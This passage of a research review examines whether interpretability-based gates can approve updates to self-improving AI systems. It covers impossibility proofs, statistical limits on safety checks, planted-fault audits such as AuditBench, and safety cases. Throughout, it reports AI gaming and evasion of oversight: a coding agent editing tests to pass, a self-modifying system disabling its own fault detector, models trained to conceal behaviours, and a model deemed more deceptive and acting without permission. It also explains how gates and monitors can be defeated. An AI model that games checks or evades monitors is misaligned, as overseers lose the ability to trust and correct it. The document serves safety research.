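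Christiano's first argument assumes that the agent shares its engineers' values, but the coding company's engineers don't know whether theirs does and need the gate to check. His confidence in testing depends on self-concealing errors being rare. He thinks they are, partly because AI design generally has no adversary looking for loopholes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which disabled its own fault detector after only two modifications, is a small-scale counterexample. Selecting for high scores can expose loopholes even when nobody is looking for them. Christiano's point about the number of changes is stronger, because a gate that has to approve ten updates can tolerate a much higher miss rate than one that has to approve a million.

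### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no fully automatic gate can be right about every update. They treat the current system p and the candidate q as programs. The gate V is also a program. It always finishes, and returns V(p, q) = 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it. To keep the proof simple, they give a program a score J of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise, J is 0. They want the gate to have two properties:

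- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts only improvements.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate accepts every improvement.

Suppose that p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and that q runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

q outputs 0 if V(p, q) = 1, and outputs 1 if V(p, q) = 0

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. Such a program exists by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can use its own full text.

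For the coding company, q would be an update that runs the gate on itself, edits tests if the gate accepts it, and repairs bugs honestly if the gate rejects it. The proof works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as some programs score higher than others, so the score could be 1 for safe programs and 0 for unsafe ones.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from the 1950s, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and extend the result to an easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a stream of proposals. The gate can still fail, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. They also provide a version of their main proofs that a computer can check, so the mathematics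 is less open to dispute than its relevance to real gates.

The theorem assumes that the gate is fully automatic, that it has to handle every possible program, and that there is no limit on how long those programs may run. Several obvious changes to the gate don't help:

- Randomness: a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin flips and take the majority verdict.
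- Secrecy: hiding the gate's code makes q harder to build, but q still exists, and a system can learn to predict a hidden gate from its decisions.
- Memory: if the gate changes as it sees more updates, a different candidate defeats it in each state.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, although it gives no reason to think that the person would do better. It also allows a gate that is sound but incomplete, such as the Gödel machine, which accepts only what it can prove. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. To confirm that J(p) = 0, the gate may have to prove that p would never output 1 however long it ran, and no proof system can do this in every case. But the missed improvements might be strange programs that no engineer would propose. The theorem doesn't rule out a sound gate that rejects one useful bug fix in ten,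 which a company could tolerate.

### What a time limit restores

Engineers can avoid the problem by scoring programs on what they output within a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. A gate can then run a fixed number of candidates for T steps each, and will find an improvement in J_T if there is one among them. The contrary candidate no longer works, because the gate takes more than T steps and a candidate that runs the gate inside itself reaches the time limit and scores 0.

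The guarantee covers only the timed score, and the true score can fall while the timed score rises. Moser and colleagues construct such a case, which we illustrate with 20 tasks. The first version solves all 20, but too slowly for the time limit, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another. After ten updates, the system solves ten tasks within the limit and fails the other ten. Its timed score has risen from 0 to 10, while its true score has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate accepted every update without making a mistake about the timed score.

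Nothing in this example tries to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the broken tasks. Comparing the internals of the two versions might reveal them sooner, if it showed that an update had removed a slow but correct procedure. Engineers would have to recognise that procedure without seeing its output.

### Reading the program instead of running it

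A gate cannot avoid the theorem by examining the candidate's code or weights without running it. The gate in the proof receives the candidate's full text, and the argument holds whatever the gate does with it. Moser and colleagues include static analysers, which examine code without executing it, among the gates they cover. The theorem would also apply to a gate made up of a sparse autoencoder, a list of suspicious features and a rule for rejecting updates that strengthen those features.

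Reading the candidates can help when they come from a narrower class. For example, a neural network of fixed size that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and outputs one token has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, and it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each. The theorem doesn't apply to this network, because a program could in principle check every input. That would take too much computation, but an explanation of how the network works might replace most of the checking with a short argument. If the network can run commands, however, it can start other programs that never stop, and the theorem may apply again to the whole agent.

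### Why overlap is expensive

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses statistics to derive a limit on safety checks. Scrivens considers a gate that accepts or rejects each update based on some of its measured features. If safe and unsafe updates overlap on those features, any range of values that lets in safe updates also lets in some unsafe ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main numerical results depend heavily on one assumption.

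Let δ be the miss rate and A the share of safe updates that the gate accepts. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that

A ≤ C·δ^β

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. He then asks for two things over an endless series of updates. The miss rates should add up to a finite total, so that risk stays limited, and the values of A should add up to infinity, so that the system never stops improving.

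The inequality can make these demands incompatible. Suppose the readings for safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart. Then we can take β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. If the engineers allow a miss rate of 1/n² on the nth update, the values of A add up to less than 10, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe updates on average, however long it ran. Scrivens acknowledges that the conflict can disappear if the permitted miss rate falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), so this part of the result isn't a general impossibility.

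His limit for a fixed number of updates is more useful. For the two bell curves, the best possible gate accepts

A = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, Φ⁻¹ reverses this, and Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, or the separation. Scrivens spreads a total miss rate of 1 over a million updates, which gives δ = 0.000001. The gate then accepts at most about 87 safe updates, even if all million proposals are safe. He compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe.

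The figure of 87 is based on an assumed separation of 1. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems, which would reduce the figure to fewer than two. The figure of 500,000 is based on the assumption that the verifier accepts half of all safe updates, but the verifiers in his experiments accepted 29% and 35%.

### What better features could buy

The formula applies to readings of a model's internals as well as to tests of its behaviour. If interpretability supplied a feature on which safe and unsafe updates were further apart, the ceiling would rise steeply:

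| Separation Δ | Safe updates accepted at a miss rate of one in a million | Safe updates accepted at a miss rate of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00016% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.0087% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 4% | 46% |
| 5 | 60% | 97% |

With a separation of 5, an ordinary classifier would accept about 600,000 safe updates in a million, more than Scrivens's verifier would. The right-hand column is closer to the tens of updates that Christiano envisions. If ten updates each have a miss rate of one in a thousand, the combined miss rate is 1%, and with a separation of 3 the gate would still accept nearly half of the safe ones.

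Existing probes give a rough idea of what is achievable. If a probe's scores for safe and harmful cases follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Δ is the distance between the curves' means in standard deviations. The best of Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests had an AUC of about 0.93 on the models they were trained on, so Δ is about 2.1. A gate with that separation would accept about 0.4% of safe updates if it let through one in a million unsafe ones, or 16% if it let through one in a thousand. Those probes read requests, though, and probes that read updates might not do as well.

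Combining readings from several probes could increase the separation. If the readings have independent errors, the combined separation is the square root of the sum of the squared separations, so six readings with a separation of 2.1 each would reach √6 × 2.1, or about 5.1. In practice, the probes would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

The larger uncertainty is in the tails of the curves. Suppose that one unsafe update in 10,000 looks exactly like a safe one on every feature the gate reads. A gate that accepts 60% of safe updates will also accept 60% of these, so its miss rate is at least 0.00006, or 60 times the target of one in a million. A high separation measured on a few hundred examples wouldn't reveal this. Engineers would need either to test millions of unsafe updates to check such a low miss rate directly, or to have some reason to believe that no unsafe update can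 look safe.

### Accepting only what is close to a safe system

Scrivens's verifier relies on distance to provide such a reason. It starts from a system with parameters θ₀ that engineers have already shown to be safe, with some margin m. For a robot, m could be the closest that it comes to any obstacle in a fixed set of journeys. The engineers also need a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the robot's path can change for each unit of change in its parameters. The gate accepts new parameters θ only if

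‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

The path then changes by less than L × m/L = m, so the robot can't hit anything on those journeys. In a test with a small controller of 240 parameters, all 200 modified versions that Scrivens sampled from the permitted region were safe.

The paper presents this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification. But the verifier is also a yes-or-no rule based on a single feature, the distance from θ₀. It avoids the limit because no unsafe systems lie within the permitted distance, so the assumption of overlap is false there. A classifier using the same feature and threshold would do equally well. For interpretability, this suggests looking for other measurable properties with a range of values that engineers can prove contains no unsafe updates.

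The number of accepted updates also makes the verifier look better than it is. Every system it accepts lies within m/L of the same starting point, so the system may have hardly changed after 500,000 accepted updates. To go further, engineers must show that a new starting point is safe and calculate its margin. Scrivens's calculations suggest that they would have to do this often. His formula for language models allows about 3.5 training steps for a model of GPT-2's size and 2.3 for one with about seven billion weights.

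In his experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, Scrivens trained an adapter with 147,456 parameters on Wikipedia text. He then estimated L, rather than deriving it from that formula, by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a safety margin. All 50 modified versions he tested inside the permitted region were safe, and he estimates that the verifier would accept 35% of safe changes.

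"Safe" here means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. An update that taught GPT-2 to give dangerous advice could pass if the model still predicted ordinary text well. The test also gives little support to the estimate of L. With m = 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the starting parameters. Eight of the 100 versions he tested outside that smaller region were unsafe. If any of the eight lay within 97 of the starting point, his L was too low. Tests in random directions are also weak evidence about training, which doesn't change parameters in random directions. If 5% of changes inside the region were unsafe, 50 random tests would still all come out safe about 8% of the time.

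For the coding agent, the engineers would have to replace perplexity with a measure such as the probability that the agent edits tests. They would also have to prove that the current model has a margin on that measure, and prove a limit on how quickly the probability can change as the weights change. A small change to the weights could still give the agent a new behavior, so the permitted region might be too small to be useful.

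### Proofs built from explanations

Distance doesn't measure what a change does. An explanation of the network could support a more selective proof, which would allow large changes to parts that don't affect safety and forbid small changes to parts that do.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn explanations of how networks work into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. An explanation can make such a proof shorter. If a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and running it on all of them is a valid but long proof. Suppose researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it. They can check how much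 more attention the network gives the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, check that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, and combine the worst cases to get a lower limit on accuracy.

The accuracy proven by the short proof can be much lower than the real accuracy, because the proof combines the worst case for attention with the worst case for copying, and the two may never occur together. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The main difficulty was the small, apparently patternless errors that an explanation leaves out. These errors compound, and a proof has to allow for all of them at their worst.

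These results suggest a demanding test of an explanation, since even an appealing one will produce a weak proof if it leaves out something important. They also suggest that a gate might run the same proof strategy on each new version and reject any version whose proven limit falls too far. But "doesn't cheat when it fixes software" lacks the exact definition and short list of inputs that finding the largest number has, and no one has an explanation of a large language model complete enough to start from.

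### Capacity and learning from correction

An approved update can also make the system harder to correct later. A change that improves a self-modifying system's present score can weaken its ability to learn from new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify capacity as the deciding factor in this tension between utility and learning. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

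Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that sorts points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and may add a higher power of x whenever that improves its score. With enough powers, it can fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit no longer shows that it has learned anything. They prove that the learner keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole set of models it could reach by modifying itself. Limiting each model separately isn't enough, because the set could still contain a model to fit any labels.

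They propose a gate with two conditions. A new model must belong to a family of limited capacity K, chosen in advance, and it must reduce the error on n validation examples by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the real improvement the engineers want, and ε allows for chance:

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/p)) / n)

where p is the accepted probability that the allowance is too small. If K = 100, p = 5% and the missing constant is 1, then 10,000 examples give an ε of about 0.10, so an update would have to reduce the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. A million examples would bring this down to about 2 points. In return, every accepted update really does reduce the average error by at least τ, with high probability. A system that starts with a 30% error rate and requires a real improvement of 1 point can therefore accept at most 30 updates.

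The guarantee concerns average error on data from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover rare disasters or an agent whose behaviour changes the data it sees. It also fails if the system can rewrite the gate. Losing the guarantee doesn't mean learning will fail, since very large networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. The researchers assume a utility function that directly rewards capacity when they prove that self-modification leads to unlimited capacity.

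*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the same team, extends the idea to human correction, mostly by argument. A system with far more capacity than the available corrections can constrain might store those corrections as exceptions without changing its general behaviour. For example, a coding agent corrected for editing tests in 50 episodes might stop editing them in those projects but continue in others.

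Their experiment is only suggestive. A small classifier that trained for longer kept almost the same accuracy, but its average gain from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. The reported spread around each figure was more than 0.3 points. The researchers also held the model's capacity fixed, so the experiment didn't test whether growing capacity causes the problem.

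Before accepting an update, a company could measure the effect directly by training copies of the current model and the candidate on the same few corrected episodes, then comparing how much test-editing falls in projects that the corrections didn't mention. If it falls much less in the candidate, the company would have a reason to reject the update even if the candidate currently behaves well. Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether concepts that matter for safety remain accessible in the model's internal representations. A probe could do part of this, for example by testing whether the candidate still distinguishes a repaired bug from an altered test. The company would still need the retraining experiment to find out whether corrections can use that distinction.

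## What evidence would justify trusting interpretability to approve updates?

Nobody can prove that a practical gate is right about every update, so the coding company has to decide how many mistakes it can tolerate and then measure how many its gate makes. How much evidence the company needs depends heavily on how many updates the gate will check.

### How low the miss rate has to be

Suppose the coding agent proposes 1,000 updates, 1% of them are unsafe, and the gate misses 10% of the unsafe ones. Each update then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of being unsafe and getting through. On average the gate accepts one unsafe update, and the chance that it accepts at least one is

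1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring that chance below 1%, the engineers need a miss rate of about 0.1%. If the gate screened only ten updates, a miss rate of 10% would be enough.

Engineers can measure the miss rate with a planted-fault test, in which one team builds a known flaw into a model or update and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. A gate with miss rate m catches all of n independent faults with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 0.1%, this falls below 5% at about 3,000 faults, so the engineers would need roughly 3,000 catches in a row to be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%. If the gate missed one, they would need about 4,700 faults in total for the same confidence. The faults also have to be independent, because 3,000 variations on the same edited test file would mostly measure how well the gate catches that one trick.

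False alarms are a separate problem because reviewers may get used to dismissing alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 updates are unsafe and the gate flags nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 safe updates, or about 50, only about 15% of the flagged updates are unsafe.

Using several checks could reduce the testing needed to show a 0.1% miss rate if their errors were independent. Three checks that each miss 10% of unsafe updates would then together miss 0.1%, and showing that a check misses no more than 10% takes only 29 planted faults without a miss. But if all three checks miss the same 1% of unsafe updates, the combined miss rate is at least 1%. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 300 planted faults with none missed by all three, and confirming a combined miss rate of 0.1% still takes about 3,000. Rejecting an update whenever any check flags it would also raise the false-alarm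 rate from 5% to about 14%, again assuming independent errors.

The engineers can't use planted faults to estimate what share of real proposals is unsafe. The 1% used here is an assumption. If the share were 5%, the target miss rate would fall to 0.02%. The share could also grow, since an agent that has already learned to cheat will put more dishonest episodes into its next batch.

Engineers need less evidence to justify using an interpretability tool if they use it only to reject updates. Suppose the other checks miss 10% of unsafe updates and a probe catches half of those. The chance of accepting at least one unsafe update falls from 63% to about 39%. The engineers benefit even if they don't know the probe's exact miss rate, as long as they don't relax the other checks because of it. They need much better evidence before they let a clean reading replace another check.

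### Explanations and forecasts

The weakest evidence is an explanation that fits updates the engineers have already studied. Suppose they know that a candidate edits tests more often than the old model. They compare the two models' internals and find a feature that grew by a similar amount. If a sparse autoencoder has 50,000 features and each has a one in 1,000 chance of matching by coincidence, about 50 will match. Engineers can rule out many of these by adding or removing each feature to see whether the behaviour changes, but they still chose the explanation after seeing the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

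A forecast recorded before the update is stronger evidence. The engineers would write down what they expect, such as a rise in test-editing from 20% to 30% on a fixed set of tasks, then train the candidate in isolation and compare its behavior with the forecast. They should also test the candidates they would have rejected, because otherwise they can't tell which rejections were false alarms.

Forecasters should give probabilities, because if 1% of updates are unsafe, somebody who calls every update safe will be right 99% of the time. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that an update is unsafe, and o is 1 if it proves unsafe and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 updates are unsafe. Somebody who always says 1% scores 0.0099. A forecaster who can see the internals gives 50% to ten updates, five of which prove unsafe, and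 0.5% to the rest, which include the other five unsafe ones. That forecaster scores 0.0075. Interpretability should get credit only for the difference between this score and that of a forecaster who sees the same data and transcripts but not the internals.

If the tests after an update miss a fault, a forecast that the update is safe will wrongly count as correct, and better scoring can't fix this. Deliberately planting a fault avoids the problem, because whoever planted it knows it is there.

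### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests, and some respond to impossible coding problems with code that recognises the test cases, which they present as a complete solution. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, the tougher of which also penalised confessions.

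The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

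Tools that read or changed the activations helped only on the easiest targets:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Standard | Almost none |
| Documents | Tougher | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Tougher | Down 3.8 points |

An extra tool can lower an auditor's hit rate because the auditor spends its effort on false leads. For example, pushing a model's activations towards honesty made it confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, and the overall hit rate with that tool was only 22.3%.

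Sparse autoencoders helped an auditor detect that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The result closest to the coding agent's problem is less encouraging. In the model that recognised test cases, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This reading was accurate, but it didn't lead the auditor to the right hypothesis. The auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

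AuditBench differs from an approval gate in three ways. The auditor's tools examined one finished model, whereas a gate can compare the candidate with its predecessor, the setting in which Minder and colleagues' method had its large advantage over chat. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none. Finally, the auditor gave ten guesses about the behaviour, whereas a gate has to produce a single decision to approve or reject the update.

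Sheshadri and colleagues review two similar games from 2025 with human players. In one, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. In the other, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A miss rate is hard to estimate from games like these because a team can't replay a game once it has learned the answer.

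### Beating a behavioural check that costs the same

Finding planted faults doesn't establish that an interpretability tool is worth using, because ordinary tests might have found them too. Suppose running and checking one test episode costs $1. For $300, the engineers have about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of episodes. To be worth the money, a $300 examination of the system's internals has to find something those 300 episodes would miss, such as a rarer fault or one with a trigger outside the test set.

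AuditBench doesn't quite make this comparison, because its 25,000-token limit covered what the auditor wrote but not the computation its tools used. Some of the best tool's lead may therefore come from extra computation.

A fair trial would give both checks the same faults and the same budget. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, the internal check finds eight that the behavioural check misses, the behavioural check finds three that the internal check misses, and the two agree on the other 89. If the checks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 23% of the time, so a trial of this size could detect only a large advantage.

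### Faults of an unfamiliar kind

The strongest evidence would be that a tool can find kinds of fault its builders didn't anticipate. Some proposed updates will probably contain such faults, and a monitor trained on known hacks may be useless against them. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours, leaving eight that weren't used in tuning.

Eight kinds are too few to justify much confidence, though. If a tool found all eight, the engineers could be 95% sure only that it would miss less than about 31% of further kinds. To get that figure below 5%, the tool would have to find all of 59 planted kinds. Both calculations assume that the planted kinds are a random sample of the kinds that future updates will produce, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.

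### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their own models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Auditors in these games also know there is something to find. In a real company, unsafe updates reach the interpretability check only if earlier checks have failed to stop them.

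Planting a fault badly can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined other researchers' "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Two of these showed the same planted belief about baking cakes about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself uselessly in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, revealed the belief more often in the other model. Across 19 such models, the tool tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

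Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained their own models with three medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had another language model audit 163 of them. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding a bias about age. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A test with many such models would overstate how well any method that reads transcripts works.

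Wang and colleagues recommend weakening a planted fault by averaging the altered weights with the originals:

W = (1 − q)·W_old + q·W_planted

For one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model closer to normal in other respects. At q = 0.6, the bias was too weak to meet the study's standard. The coding company could use the same method to create faults of different strengths and find the strength at which its tools begin to fail. Wang and colleagues caution that the link they found between a model's health and a tool's success is only a correlation.

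Faults that arose naturally would make a better test, and companies do find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures its evaluations had missed, and that the company then paused access and built new evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

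These problems were found through behavioural tests and use. A company that finds such a problem could give the old and new models to a team that hasn't been told what went wrong, and see whether the team can find it by examining the models' internals. A handful of cases can't establish a miss rate of 0.1%, but engineers would learn something from each one that they can't learn from a planted fault.

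### Failures that nobody can test directly

Some failures are too dangerous to test, a problem Joe Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Engineers can train and test an AI only where its mistakes are survivable. They then have to rely on it to behave well when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If it doesn't, they can't correct the mistake and try again.

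Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. The AI also needs to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every one imaginable. But each move to a new kind of dangerous situation is another first attempt, and any update that makes a self-updating system much more capable could create such a situation. More capable systems can also do harm in more situations, which leaves fewer where they can be tested safely.

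The coding company can't risk a customer's only backups to find out whether its agent would destroy them, but it can test the agent with fake ones. This is good evidence only if the agent treats fake and real backups alike, and internal evidence could help check that in a way more tests wouldn't. Engineers could look for a representation of "this is a test", suppress it, and run the episode again. If the agent now deletes the backups, its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, that is only mildly reassuring, because the engineers may have suppressed the wrong representation.

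Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after each change to an AI to get a summary of how it acts on every input that is safe to test. He expects such studies of behaviour to be very powerful, but considers it an open question how much behavioural science and transparency together can establish about dangerous inputs.

### Safety cases for training

If no single test is enough, a company has to combine several kinds of evidence into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries.

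On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases from deployment to training. The company proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

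For the coding agent, such a case might include four claims: the 1,000 episodes contain little cheating, the candidate cheats no more than the current model, the gate would have detected any increase in cheating, and the company could contain and reverse any mistake. Interpretability could support the second and third claims. The results of planted-fault tests are evidence for or against the third, because it concerns the gate's miss rate.

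OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on evidence other than interpretability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up training data, keep tamper-proof transcripts, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which that recognition blocks progress. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that a colleague would write a dissent looking for flaws in each safety case, and that any senior reviewer could veto the run.

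According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activations at every token it generates. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. A clean reading from the classifiers doesn't by itself approve anything. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

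An alarm also helps only if people respond to it properly. By August, OpenAI expected staff to pause a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In the September incident, the run continued long after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The new guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Going by Wallstreetcn's description, that rule might not have stopped this run, because someone had acknowledged the alert in time.

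By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it has less confidence in a model's alignment.

Outside experts are to examine some of this evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them, Goodfire, will send interpretability researchers to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

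- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The argument depends heavily on the last claim, because detecting no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

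### Keeping the approver out of reach

Evidence about an approval gate holds only while the gate stays the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure. Researchers gave it benchmark tasks involving websites that couldn't prove their identity in the normal way. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

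Pu and colleagues conclude that when the improvement procedure changes, developers have to reassess the tests and safeguards that govern later updates. They recommend running two copies of the system from the same point with equal budgets, one using the old procedure and one the new. For the coding company, having caught 3,000 faults under the old procedure would be little evidence that it could catch the different kinds of fault a new procedure produces.

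Gong and colleagues also call for independent verification and authorisation of updates. At a minimum, the agent shouldn't be able to write to the gate's code, its thresholds, its labelled episodes or its collection of planted faults. It also shouldn't choose which transcripts the gate receives. Running the gate on a separate server can provide most of this protection. Interpretability tools can never be fully separate, because the activations they read come from the network that the update has changed. A hidden test that runs on the company's own machines doesn't have this weakness.

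Independence becomes harder to maintain as AI systems take over the checking. Under OpenAI's guidelines, agents find and repair flawed training environments, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Carlsmith hopes that AI labour will speed up the research that motivation control requires. But a repair proposed by an automated researcher is also a proposed update. If the coding agent rewrote a training environment to prevent test-editing, engineers would need to check the repair against hacks the agent hadn't seen. A reviewer that was a copy of the agent might share the blind spot that produced the flaw. A different model would be a better choice, but two models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes, and only testing them together would show how often they do.

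### The evidence for each risk

| Risk | What engineers must show | What researchers have shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exploration | Readings taken before an action warn of dangerous commands, including unfamiliar ones, early enough for software to block them. | Researchers can read and change a Sokoban agent's planned moves. OpenAI uses activation classifiers to monitor training. | Miss rates for agents that run real commands, measured on dangers left out of the probe's training |
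| Side effects of an update | A comparison of two versions finds harmful changes that nobody named in advance and passes most harmless updates. | Model diffing often reveals the subject of narrow training, and some features control the unwanted behaviour. | Blind tests on broad updates with natural faults, against an audit of outputs that costs the same |
| Reward hacking | A monitor catches new kinds of hack and distinguishes them from legitimate work, such as repairing a faulty test. | Monitors detect familiar hacks in small models. In AuditBench, relevant features appeared but the auditor missed the cheating. | Tests on withheld kinds of hack, with planted answers and enough cases to measure a low miss rate |
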